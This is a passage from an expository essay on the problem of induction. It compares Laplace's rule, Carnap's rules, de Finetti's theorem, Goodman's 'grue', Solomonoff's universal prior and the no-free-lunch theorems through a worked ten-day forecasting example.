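∫ pʳ⁺¹(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp / ∫ pʳ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ dp = (r + 1) / (m + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The lower integral is the probability of the record, averaged over all the chances. The upper one is the probability of the same record followed by another success.

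We can get the same answer without calculus from a picture close to one in Bayes's essay. A marker lands at random on a line. Each day another point lands at random, and we write 1 if it is to the left of the marker and 0 if it is to the right. The marker's position represents the unknown chance of a 1. After ten days the line has eleven points, counting the marker, which divide it into twelve gaps. For someone who knows only the order of the points, the next point is equally likely to land in any gap. Nine of the daily points are to the left of the marker, so ten of the gaps are too, and the probability of a 1 on day eleven is 10/12.

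Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took history to have lasted 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds would be far higher for someone who understood what regulates the days, knowledge the rule leaves out.

The rule can make the next sunrise very probable, but Costa (2025) explains in *From Hume to Jaynes* that no number of sunrises can make it probable that the sun will always rise, because Laplace's prior gives probability zero to the chance being exactly 1. The British scientist Harold Jeffreys therefore gave half of the prior to the law that the chance is exactly 1 and spread the other half evenly. After n successes in a row, the posterior probability of the law is (n + 1)/(n + 2). On the ten-day record, it would have reached 5/6 after day four and fallen to zero on day five. Costa objects that the share initially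 given to the law is arbitrary and cannot be derived from data.

In 1918 Broad reworked Laplace's analysis for a finite population in which nobody observes the same member twice. Suppose there will be twenty days, and every total of 1s from 0 to 20 has the same prior probability. After four 1s in a row, the probability of a 1 on the next day is 5/6, as in Laplace's rule, but the probability of a 1 on all twenty days is only 5/21.

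### Other priors, other forecasts

Different priors lead from the same ten days to very different forecasts.

| Starting assumption | Probability of a 1 on day eleven |
|---|---|
| All chances of a 1 are equally likely (Laplace) | 10/12 |
| All sequences of 1s and 0s are equally likely | 1/2 |
| The reversed rule | 2/12 |
| An urn began with ten 1s and ten 0s and loses one ball a day | 1/10 |

If all sequences are equally likely, the result is the even forecaster, because exactly two eleven-day sequences begin with the ten-day record, one ending in 1 and the other in 0. The reversed rule swaps the counts in Laplace's rule, so the probability of a 1 is the number of 0s plus one, divided by the number of days plus two. In the urn case, nine 1s and one 0 have been drawn, leaving one 1 and nine 0s.

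Yudkowsky imagined drawing nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. If all chances of red were equally likely at the start, the probability that the next ball is red is 4/11. If the urn began with ten balls of each colour, seven of the remaining eleven are red, so the probability is 7/11. He concluded that the rules of updating do not by themselves solve the problem of induction.

The reversed rule holds for a variant of Pólya's urn, which Zabell (1991) counts among the basic elements of the classical theory. Pólya's urn starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 0. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and adds a new ball with the same mark. After the ten-day record the urn holds ten 1s and two 0s, so the probability of a 1 is 10/12. In the variant, the new ball has the opposite mark. After the same record the urn holds two 1s and ten 0s, so the probability of a 1 is 2/12.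 Anyone who knew that the outcomes came from this second urn would be right to follow the reversed rule.

### Carnap's family of rules

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher who hoped to turn induction into a branch of logic, described a whole family of rules in 1952. If an outcome i has occurred N_i times in N trials, and there are t possible outcomes, the probability that it occurs next is

(N_i + k) / (N + kt)

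for some positive number k. The rule works as though one had already seen each outcome k times before the record began. For a 1 on day eleven, N_i is 9, N is 10 and t is 2.

| k | Probability of a 1 on day eleven |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.502 |

With k = 1 this is Laplace's rule, and with k = 1/2 it is the rule that follows from a prior Jeffreys recommended in 1946. Statisticians have offered the priors behind both rules as "noninformative", for use when one knows nothing about the chance. Martin and colleagues ask why two expressions of the same ignorance should lead to different answers from the same data. Their method uses no prior, and for unbroken runs of successes its estimate generally falls between the other two.

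Every positive k puts the majority forecaster ahead of the minority forecaster on this record, but a person with k = 1,000 is hardly more confident of a 1 than the even forecaster. The ten days do not determine k, so somebody has to choose it. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had earlier proposed that the probability of an outcome should depend only on how often it has occurred and how many trials there have been. This postulate does not determine k either, and it cannot exclude the reversed rule on its own, because that rule also satisfies it.

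Records of other series can inform the choice of k. Wu describes a model by Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007) that learns how much members vary within several categories and applies what it learned to a new category. If a hundred earlier series had each consisted almost entirely of one outcome, a small k would look sensible for a new series. But the learner then needs a prior over values of k and a reason to think the new series is like the old ones.

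### What coherence requires

Some parts of Bayesianism need no support from experience. Several arguments are meant to show that a rational person's degrees of belief must be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability.

One argument concerns bets. Suppose someone gives probability 0.8 to a 1 on day eleven and 0.4 to a 0, and will buy tickets at matching prices. A bookmaker can sell them a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome is 1 for 80 cents, and another that pays a dollar if it is 0 for 40 cents. The buyer spends $1.20 and gets exactly one dollar back. A set of bets that loses money whatever happens is called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, and Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, used such arguments to show that coherent betting prices must follow the probability rules.

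A similar argument supports conditionalisation. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to a 1 today and probability 2/3 to a 1 tomorrow given a 1 today, but plans to give only 1/2 to a 1 tomorrow after seeing a 1 today. A bookmaker who knows the plan can proceed as follows.

1. The bookmaker sells them, for $8, a ticket that pays $12 if tomorrow brings a 1, with a refund if today brings a 0.
2. The bookmaker also offers them an even bet in which they win $1 if today brings a 1 and lose $1 if it does not.
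3. If today brings a 1, the bookmaker buys the ticket back for $6, which they now think is a fair price.

If today's outcome is 1, they lose $2 on the ticket and win $1 on the bet. If it is 0, they get their refund and lose $1 on the bet. They lose $1 either way, although each transaction seemed fair to them when they made it.

Some philosophers doubt that losing money shows that a belief is irrational, so the philosopher James Joyce defended coherence in 1998 by appealing to accuracy instead. One measure of inaccuracy penalises each probability by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The incoherent pair 0.8 and 0.4 gets a total penalty of 0.20 if day eleven brings a 1 and 1.00 if it brings a 0. The coherent pair 0.7 and 0.3 gets 0.18 and 0.98, so it is more accurate in both cases. In 2006 Hilary Greaves and David Wallace showed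 that conditionalisation has the highest expected accuracy of any updating plan, judged by a person's own prior.

The physicists Richard Cox and E. T. Jaynes derived the rules of probability from requirements on reasoning. As Costa summarises Jaynes's version, a real number represents how plausible a claim is given some information, different valid routes to a conclusion must produce the same number, and the numbers must become 0 or 1 when the information is complete. With some technical assumptions, these requirements imply the usual rules for adding and multiplying probabilities.

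None of these arguments rules out the reversed rule. Over two days, it gives probability 1/6 to the sequence 1 1, 1/3 to 1 0, 1/3 to 0 1 and 1/6 to 0 0, which add up to 1. If day one brings a 1, conditionalisation divides 1/6 by 1/2, so the probability of a 1 on day two becomes 1/3, as the reversed rule requires. Multiplying the daily forecasts extends the calculation to any number of days. A person with this prior would forecast a 0 on day eleven without being open to a Dutch book, and would expect switching to Laplace's rule to make them less accurate.

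### De Finetti's theorem

Observations are exchangeable for someone who thinks their order doesn't affect their joint probability. They are exchangeable under Laplace's rule, which gives 1 1 0 and 1 0 1 the same probability, 1/12. They are not exchangeable under the reversed rule, which gives 1 1 0 a probability of 1/8 and 1 0 1 a probability of 1/6.

De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an unlimited sequence of 1s and 0s as exchangeable must reason as if there were a fixed but unknown chance p of a 1 each day, with a prior over the values of p. The probability of any particular sequence with r 1s in m days is the average of pʳ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʳ over that prior. This reasoning doesn't require a belief that chances exist. De Finetti didn't believe they do, and he valued the theorem because it replaced talk of unknown chances with a judgement that the order of the 1s and 0s doesn't affect a sequence's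 probability.

It follows that seeing a 1 can never make a further 1 less likely:

1. Before any evidence, the probability of a 1 is the average of p.
2. After a 1, the probability of another is the average of p² divided by the average of p.
3. The average of p² is never less than the square of the average of p.
4. So the probability after a 1 is at least as high as it was before.

The same reasoning applies after any record, with the posterior over p in place of the prior. Under the reversed rule, a 1 on day one lowers the probability of a 1 on day two from 1/2 to 1/3, which is impossible under any exchangeable prior over an unlimited sequence.

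Exchangeability alone is not enough to rank the majority forecaster first. Someone who is certain that the chance of a 1 is 0.1 regards the days as exchangeable and will always expect a 0. Suppose a person also treats the two outcomes alike, so that a chance of 0.9 has the same prior as a chance of 0.1, 0.7 the same as 0.3, and so on. The ten-day record contains more 1s than 0s, so it favours the higher chance in each pair. The probability of a 1 on day eleven then rises above 1/2, unless the person was certain that the chance was exactly 1/2, as the even forecaster is.

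These premises are weaker than the uniformity principle because they only give the majority forecaster an advantage, but they are still not neutral. Treating all the days as exchangeable assumes in advance that day eleven is not special, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that exchangeability is a natural way to formalise Hume's assumption that the past resembles the future. The steady and switching hypotheses show how large an effect this assumption has. Over the first twenty days, Laplace's prior gives 1/420 to the sequence the steady hypothesis predicts and 1/3,527,160 to the one the switching hypothesis predicts, so the steady sequence is 8,398 times as probable before anyone has seen an outcome. The ratio is the same after ten days, because evidence that both hypotheses entail does not change their relative probability.

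De Finetti's theorem also requires an unlimited sequence. Suppose someone draws balls without replacement from an urn with ten 1s and ten 0s. Every order of the twenty balls is equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable, but the theorem does not apply because the sequence has to stop after twenty draws. Each 1 drawn makes the next 1 less likely, so after the ten-day record the rarer outcome is more likely to come next. Kerns (2006) cites a result showing that every finite exchangeable system is equivalent to drawing without replacement from an urn whose contents may be uncertain.

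The effect applies to sunrises, since the sun will rise only a finite number of times, but it shrinks as the urn grows. If the urn began with a million 1s and a million 0s, the probability of a 1 after the ten-day record would be about 0.499998. Someone certain of those contents would make nearly the same forecasts as the even forecaster.

### When different priors converge

Bayesians often reply that the choice of prior matters less as evidence accumulates. After ten days, Carnap's rule gave forecasts of 0.83 with k = 1 and 0.63 with k = 10. If the record grows to 1,000 days, and 900 of them are 1s, the forecasts become 0.899 and 0.892.

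In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people conditionalise on the same growing body of evidence, and neither gives probability zero to anything the other thinks possible, then each is certain that their forecasts will converge. Other theorems show that a Bayesian's probabilities will settle on the true hypothesis, but they require that this hypothesis be among those the person considers, or at least close to one of them, and that the evidence be able to distinguish it from its rivals.

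A follower of the reversed rule does not converge with a follower of Laplace's. After 1,000 days with 900 1s, the reversed rule puts the probability of another 1 at only 0.101. The theorem does not apply because the two priors violate its condition. Under the reversed rule, whichever outcome falls behind becomes more likely, so its follower is certain that the long-run share of 1s will be exactly one half. Laplace's prior gives that share probability zero.

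Costa endorses what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that no empirical hypothesis should have a prior of 0 or 1, because no evidence could then change it. This is good advice, but it doesn't rule out such clashes, because nobody can follow it for every hypothesis at once. There are uncountably many possible long-run shares, and only countably many can have a probability above zero. Laplace's prior, for example, gives every exact share a probability of zero.

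The theorems also concern the long run, while the forecast for day eleven has to rest on ten days of observations. And learning the truth is certain only in the sense that each person's own prior gives it probability one. Someone may still never learn the truth, without contradicting the theorems, if the actual sequence is among those to which their prior gave a total probability of zero.

### Goodman's "grue"

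The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 that inductive rules also depend on the words used to describe the evidence. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same record of success, but they imply different colors for emeralds first observed after t.

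The same thing can happen on the ten-day record. A day is oneish if it is one of the first ten and its outcome is 1, or if it comes later and its outcome is 0. All other days are zeroish. The record contains nine oneish days and one zeroish day. Applied to these words, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 10/12 that day eleven will be oneish, and so that its outcome will be 0. This is the same forecast that the reversed rule made in the original vocabulary.

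An obvious objection is that "oneish" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered that artificiality is relative. Someone who grew up with "oneish" and "zeroish" would define a 1 as a day that is oneish up to day ten and zeroish afterwards, and would complain that our word mentions a date. The problem also arises without dates. Martin and colleagues compare "all swans are white" with "all swans are black, except in Raleigh, where they are white", for someone who looks at swans only in Raleigh.

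For a Bayesian, the choice of vocabulary is part of the prior. Assuming that days are exchangeable when described as 1 and 0 is different from assuming that they are exchangeable when described as oneish and zeroish. For an unlimited sequence, the only probabilities that are exchangeable in both vocabularies are the even forecaster's. A person who wants to learn from the record therefore has to favour some words over others before looking at it. Goodman favoured words that people have often used in past predictions, which he called entrenched. This describes our practice well, but a doubter will ask why past usage should be a guide to day eleven. Other theorists have tried to limit the freedom to choose a prior by tying it to program length.

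### The principle of indifference

Laplace justified a uniform prior by the principle of indifference, which gives hypotheses equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. If this principle is a priori and leads to Laplace's rule, it answers Hume, because it would rank the majority forecaster first without any premise about how nature behaves.

The principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities. A person who has no reason to favour any value of the chance p has no reason to favour any value of p² either. If one treats all values of p equally, the claim that p is at most 1/2 has probability 1/2. If one instead treats all values of p² equally, the same claim has probability 1/4, because p is at most 1/2 exactly when p² is at most 1/4. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published paradoxes of this kind in 1888.

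Wu finds a simpler case in Hume's *Treatise*. A die has one mark on four of its faces and another mark on the remaining two. Indifference between the faces gives the marks probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, whereas indifference between the marks would give each 1/2. The die's physical structure justifies counting faces. We know of no such structure behind the ten-day record. Indifference between chances gives a probability of 10/12 for a 1 on day eleven, and indifference between sequences gives 1/2.

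In 2009, Michael Huemer proposed repairing the principle of indifference by applying it only to the possibilities that are most basic in the order of explanation. A chance helps explain a sequence of outcomes, but not vice versa, so on his view we should be indifferent between chances. This leads to Laplace's rule and ranks the majority forecaster first. The proposal is appealing because most people would agree that causes are more basic than effects, whatever they think about induction.

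However, Huemer's principle selects Laplace's prior only if one chance governs all the days. Suppose one chance governs the first ten days and another governs the rest. These two chances are as basic as Laplace's single chance, since they also explain outcomes. If we are indifferent between all possible pairs of chances, the first ten days provide no information about the later chance, and the probability of a 1 on day eleven is 1/2. A defender of Huemer can say that one lasting chance is a better explanation than two temporary ones. That may be true, but it is a further premise, and it favours the majority forecaster.

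Roger White suggested in 2015 that we can reasonably expect induction to be reliable because it would fail only if things were arranged in a very specific way. If few of the possible arrangements are like this, spreading belief evenly over all of them makes failure unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the "no free lunch" theorems of the computer scientist David Wolpert cause difficulties for this argument. If all sequences of future events are equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error rate of 1/2, the same as random guessing. Half of all sequences defeat the majority forecaster on day eleven, so such sequences are not rare.

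Most Bayesians have given up looking for a prior that can be justified a priori. Subjectivists, who follow Ramsey and de Finetti, hold that a prior may express personal opinion or background knowledge and that no coherent prior is unreasonable in itself.

### Howson's verdict and its critics

In 2000, the British philosopher Colin Howson approached Hume's problem by comparing Bayesian reasoning with deductive logic, which determines what follows from premises but doesn't supply them. In Bayesian reasoning, the prior and the evidence are the premises, and the posterior is the conclusion. On this view, an inductive argument is sound if the updating is done correctly, and it can reach a substantive conclusion only if the prior contains a substantive assumption. Howson thought this solved Hume's problem because it justifies inductive reasoning without having to justify the resulting beliefs.

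On this account, followers of Laplace's rule and of the reversed rule reason equally well about day eleven, just as two people can argue validly from contradictory premises. Samir Okasha and Marc Lange have both objected that this doesn't tell us what we should believe about the unobserved. Updating can justify a posterior only if the prior already had some justification.

In *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, de Canson (2025) draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce to develop a reply on Howson's behalf. Peirce thought that nobody can begin an inquiry by doubting everything. We start with the beliefs we happen to have, and only changes to them need justification. Conditionalisation would then solve the problem of induction by specifying which changes to make.

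De Canson argues that this reply fails too. Conditionalisation requires people to stay as close to their priors as the new evidence allows, but there is no reason to stay close to a prior that has nothing to recommend it. The arguments for conditionalisation do not supply one. The Dutch book argument shows only that one should not combine a given prior with a different way of updating, and a person can comply by abandoning the prior. The accuracy argument does recommend a particular posterior, but it relies on an estimate of accuracy calculated from the prior. De Canson concludes that a posterior cannot inherit normative weight from a prior that has none.

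This is a strong objection to the claim that conditionalisation tells a person what to believe, but a weaker objection to the comparison with deduction. Someone who accepts A and "if A then B" can also avoid accepting B by giving up A, and nobody concludes that modus ponens is not a rule of logic. Howson could therefore keep his logic if he conceded that it only detects bad combinations of prior, evidence and posterior, which do not include the reversed forecaster's combination.

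Wu asks instead where the hypotheses come from. Updating changes the probability that one event causes another, but it does not explain how a learner came to understand causation or to sort events into kinds. Hume tried to explain this through custom. Wu's question is mainly psychological, and answering it would not show which prior is best. But it applies to the choice between "1" and "oneish", since a learner has to classify days in some way before updating can begin.

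Costa defends the Bayesian approach by arguing that Hume's problem dissolves once we ask for coherence instead of certainty. On this view, we do not have to assume that nature is uniform. We assign the most coherent probability given our information, which for another sunrise after n in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), and revise it if the sun fails to rise. But coherence does not select that number, since the reversed rule, which gives 1/(n + 2), is also coherent. Costa also recommends the principle of maximum entropy, under which we adopt the most evenly spread probabilities that fit what we know. Applying it to chances gives Laplace's prior, but applying it to sequences of days makes every sequence equally likely, so the forecast for day eleven stays at 1/2 even after ten sunrises.

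## Ranking hypotheses by simplicity

The steady and switching hypotheses both fit all ten days of the record, so any preference between them has to come from the prior. Most people would call the steady hypothesis simpler. It predicts a 1 every day except the fifth, while the switching hypothesis adds that 0s begin after day ten. Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the data equally well, a principle called Occam's razor after the medieval thinker William of Ockham. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned this preference for simplicity into a prior.

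### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints a sequence of 1s and 0s. A program n bits long gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If the shortest program for the steady hypothesis has 20 bits, and adding "0 ever after day ten" takes ten more, the longer program gets 1/1024 of the shorter one's weight.

| Hypothesis | Program length | Weight |
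|---|---|---|
| Steady | 20 bits | about 1 in a million |
| Switching | 30 bits | about 1 in a billion |

The steady hypothesis starts with odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and keeps them through day ten because both programs print the record correctly. If these were the only two hypotheses, the probability of a 1 on day eleven would be 1,024/1,025.

The weights have a simple interpretation. If someone writes a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, the chance of producing one particular 20-bit program is 2⁻²⁰. The probability of a record x is then the chance that a program written in this way prints something that begins with x:

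P(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

In the programming language, no program can be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The probability of a 1 on the next day is P(x followed by 1) / P(x). The scheme also covers hypotheses about chances, because a machine can use further coin tosses to decide what to print.

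Solomonoff's prior avoids a difficulty with Laplace's, which gave probability zero to the law that the sun always rises. A short program prints 1 for ever, with 1 standing for a sunrise, so the law has a positive prior probability, and a long enough run of sunrises can make it probable. The prior also gives some probability to a switch to 0. A switch is usually less probable on later dates because they take more bits to specify, but day 1,048,576 is two to the twentieth power, so a program can specify it more briefly than most of its neighbours. After an unbroken run of 1s up to that day, a switch is slightly more likely under the prior than it was on the days just before.

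### A limit on total error

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that a forecaster using this prior makes only a limited amount of error, provided that the outcomes come from a computable source, meaning one whose chances a program can calculate. Let the squared error on a given day be the square of the difference between the forecaster's probability of a 1 and the source's. If the source has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ in the prior, the expected total of the squared errors over all future days is at most

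K ln 2 / 2

For a source that takes 100 bits to describe, this is 100 × 0.693 / 2, or about 35. Since the total covers infinitely many days, the errors must shrink towards zero. On average, the forecaster's probability will be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 days, however long the sequence runs.

The proof uses log loss, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. The loss is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2 and 3.3 bits for a probability of 0.1.

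1. The forecaster's probability for a record is a weighted sum over all the sources, in which the true source has weight 2⁻ᴷ. It is therefore at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability the true source gives.
2. So the forecaster's total log loss is at most K bits more than that of someone who knows the true source. In natural logarithms, this is K ln 2.
3. In natural logarithms, the expected extra loss on any one day is at least twice the squared error.
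4. So twice the expected total squared error is at most K ln 2.

Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, gives the bound in terms of log loss and notes that the theorem also holds for squared error. The result is impressive because the forecaster needs to know only that the source is computable.

However, the bound is almost no help for day eleven. Suppose a source with K = 100 prints one fixed sequence. A forecaster could give the true outcome a probability of only 0.1 on each of the first eleven days and lose just 37 of the 100 bits the theorem allows. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the steady hypothesis. It limits the total squared error to about 7 if the steady hypothesis is true and to about 10 if the switching hypothesis is true, so it guarantees eventual success in both cases.

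### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Solomonoff required a universal machine, one that can imitate any other machine when given a description of it. We can run a program written for machine A on machine B by putting a description of A in front of the program, so the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data on the two machines never differ by more than a fixed number of bits, however long the data. This result, the invariance theorem, is the main reason for calling the prior objective.

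The fixed number of bits can be as large as we like, and ten bits are enough to reverse the ranking. Suppose that a second machine, just as universal as the first, has built-in instructions for "oneish" and "zeroish", the date-dependent words from the discussion of Goodman's "grue". On this machine the switching hypothesis has the shorter program, because it predicts that every day except the fifth is oneish, while the steady hypothesis needs an extra clause about day ten. If that clause adds ten bits, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of a 0 on day eleven.

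A 1 on day eleven would refute the switching hypothesis, but someone could then propose a third machine on which a switch after day eleven has a short program. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) points out that for any sequence, the ratio of the probabilities that two machines assign to it can be "literally anything". Even if we fix both machines in advance, their forecasts never come to agree on some sequences.

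Dismissing the second machine as contrived requires a standard for which machines are natural, and nobody has found one that does not depend on a prior choice. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to define a version of the theory that is the same for every machine, and concluded that the dependence on the machine could not be removed completely. Solomonoff long considered this dependence a serious flaw and looked for an objective machine, but he later accepted the choice as subjective and as a good place to put prior information. The choice of machine therefore has the same role as the number k in Carnap's family of rules. A person who picks a machine on which "1 every day" is short has favoured the majority forecaster before the first day.

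### Sources without programs

The error bound also requires the source to be computable. There are countably many programs but uncountably many infinite sequences, so almost all infinite sequences have no program that prints them. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians are.

This assumption is weaker than it may sound. A fair coin will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program prints, but its chances are computable, so the theorem applies to it. Because the assumption is so weak, it does little to rank the forecasters. The steady source is computable, but so are the switching source and the variant of Pólya's urn in which every 1 makes a further 1 less likely. Someone who assumes only that nature is computable has no reason yet to expect a 1 on day eleven, because the preference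 for a 1 comes from the weights, which depend on the machine.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

Solomonoff's forecaster is not computable, and a proof by the American philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that this is unavoidable. In 1963 Putnam argued against Carnap's attempt to find a general formal method of induction. He thought such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern, and should be computable itself, since otherwise nobody could use it. He proved that no method can meet both requirements. A simple version of the proof follows.

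1. Take any computable forecaster.
2. Each day, calculate the probability it gives to a 1.
3. If that probability is 1/2 or less, let the outcome be 1. Otherwise let it be 0.
4. The resulting sequence is computable, because the forecaster is.
5. The forecaster never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the pattern.

The missed pattern can be simple, as Laplace's rule shows. On day one, the rule assigns a probability of 1/2 to a 1, so the outcome is 1. On day two, it assigns 2/3, so the outcome is 0. The next two probabilities are 1/2 and 3/5, so the next outcomes are 1 and 0. The sequence that defeats the rule therefore alternates between 1 and 0.

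We could add the alternating pattern to the forecaster's repertoire, but the new forecaster will fail to learn some other sequence. Putnam concluded that "there cannot exist a cleverest learning machine" (quoted in Belot 2020, *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*). For any learning machine, someone can build another that learns every sequence the first one learns and one more.

Solomonoff's forecaster detects every computable pattern, so it must fail Putnam's other requirement. To complete the sum P(x), we would have to know which programs will eventually print x, and no general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for a year will ever print anything more. A computer can still improve its estimate of P(x) by adding each program's weight when that program prints x. But a forecast is the ratio of two such sums, so its estimate can rise or fall, and we cannot tell how close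 it is to the true value.

Defenders often reply that an approximation is good enough. Sterkenburg answers that to make a forecast, we have to stop the calculation somewhere, and if we follow a computable rule about when to stop, we get a computable forecaster, to which Putnam's proof applies. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds that the appeal to approximation conflicts with defenders' usual argument that the choice of machine is harmless because different machines lead to the same forecasts in the long run. Different computable approximations do not always converge, so a defender who uses them to make the method usable can no longer rely on that argument.

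### The case for a universal prior

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff's theory essentially solves the problem of induction. They see it as a combination of two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the observations, and Ockham advised choosing the simplest. Solomonoff's prior keeps all of them and gives the simpler ones more weight. The theory is also very general, because we can rewrite most learning problems as predicting the next item in a sequence. To classify a new object, for example, we can list earlier objects with their classes, add the new object, and predict what comes next.

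Rathmanner and Hutter emphasise how little the theory assumes. A forecaster who uses it expects the world to have some structure but does not have to say which kind. The theory can handle the alternating record that defeats the majority rule, because a short program prints that record. They add that everyone, scientists included, already relies on a bias towards simplicity and structure, and that denying the structure we see around us would be absurd.

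This generality is an advantage over any single inductive rule. However, the switching hypothesis also describes a structured world, so expecting the world to have some structure is not a reason to reject it. Rathmanner and Hutter's evidence that the world has structure also comes from past observation, so their argument is open to Hume's charge of circularity. They acknowledge that this charge has been made against a related assumption, that a hypothesis that fits many training examples will also fit new ones.

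### Whether the prior justifies Occam's razor

In 2016, Sterkenburg rebutted an argument for simplicity that seems better, which is based on the error bound. According to this argument, a preference for simplicity leads to the truth because Solomonoff's forecasters prefer simple continuations and Solomonoff proved that they are reliable. Sterkenburg used a theorem by Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter. Roughly, they proved that the forecasters we get by weighting programs on universal machines are exactly the Bayesian forecasters that spread a computable prior over all the sources whose probabilities a computer can approximate from below.

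After this translation, the argument is that forecasters who assume the source is computable are reliable if it is computable. That is true, but it is a case of the convergence theorems for Bayesian updating, which hold for any source with a positive weight, simple or not. If we swapped the weights of the steady and switching hypotheses, the forecaster would still be reliable in both worlds, and only the speed guaranteed by the bound would change.

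The weights in a prior over infinitely many hypotheses must shrink as we go down any list of them, because infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. This doesn't mean that the prior must eventually favour simple hypotheses. We can list the hypotheses in any order, and the requirement that the weights add up to 1 doesn't place the steady hypothesis ahead of the switching one.

Reza Negarestani made a broader argument in the journal Glass Bead, that Occam's razor becomes arbitrary when a formula applies it to everything. Scientists use simplicity as a practical tool within a particular theory, where they can say what makes one account simpler than another, and a universal formula removes that context. The problem of choosing a machine supports his argument. Physicists can often give reasons for preferring one description of a planet's orbit, but for the ten-day record we have no theory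 for deciding which instructions a machine should have built in.

### Laws without limits of time or place

Some philosophers prefer the steady hypothesis because it explains more, even if it takes more bits to write down. David Armstrong and John Foster argued that a long regularity would be an incredible coincidence unless a law of nature produced it, and that a law holding at all times and places explains it better than one that holds only for a limited time. BonJour similarly held that we can know a priori that a stable proportion in a large body of evidence probably has an explanation, and that the best one is an objective regularity robust enough to last. If they are right, we can infer the law from the record and then deduce the forecast for day eleven. The inference rules out pure chance as a likely cause of a long regularity, but it doesn't rule out a law that holds only until day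 ten. Foster thought such a law would add a mystery, since nothing explains why it stops then. Helen Beebee and other critics reply that this begs the question, because a limited law looks mysterious only to someone who already expects laws to continue.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s, is computer science's version of Hume's argument that reason alone cannot favour induction. It concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples and then labels new ones. If there are two possible labels and every way of labelling the cases is equally likely, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 on the cases it has not seen.

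Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the theorems with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Suppose a program has learned which of six kinds are tasty and which are not. There are four ways to label the other two. Whatever the program predicts, it gets both right in one case, one right in two cases, and neither right in one.

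The same calculation works for the two days after the ten-day record. The record has nine 1s and one 0, so two more days cannot change which outcome is more common. On both days, the majority forecaster will predict 1 and the minority forecaster will predict 0. The even forecaster gets half a point each day for its probability of 1/2.

| Days eleven and twelve | Majority | Minority | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
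| 1 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Schurz (2019), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem*, proves a stronger result for forecasters that predict either 1 or 0 each day. There are 1,024 possible ten-day sequences, and each such forecaster gets exactly nine days right on ten of them. The majority forecaster did so on our record, and the minority forecaster would do so on ten other sequences. More sophisticated methods are no better on average. Schurz describes one that looks for repeating pairs of outcomes and so learns to predict the alternating record, but its failures on other sequences offset this success.

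Schurz used this result against White's suggestion that induction fails only if the world happens to be arranged in a special way. White could reply that for most sequences, some inductive method or other will succeed. Schurz could not prove this false, but he pointed out that it would not help, because different inductive methods make opposite forecasts and no single method succeeds on every sequence where at least one of them does.

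The tie also depends on how we score the forecasts. If the penalty is the squared distance between forecast and outcome, the even forecaster has an expected penalty of 1/4 a day, and each rival has an expected penalty of 1/2. Equal weight on all sequences then favours the even forecaster, who ignores the record.

### Equal weight is also a prior

Giving every sequence the same weight is a very strong assumption, though it may look like no assumption at all. It is the even forecaster's prior, under which the forecast stays at 1/2 whatever the evidence. R. Bharat Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that this describes "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Someone with this prior is certain that half the outcomes will be 1s in the long run and that no program prints the sequence.

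This prior is far from Solomonoff's. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than a sequence of n bits, so fewer than one sequence in 1,024 has such a program. Equal weights therefore put nearly all the probability on sequences that no program can shorten by more than ten bits, while Solomonoff's weights favour the few that have short programs. Rathmanner and Hutter call the assumption of equal weights misguided, because nobody who has seen only black ravens thinks the next one is as likely to be white as black. They are right about what people think, but a doubter will still ask what justifies thinking it.

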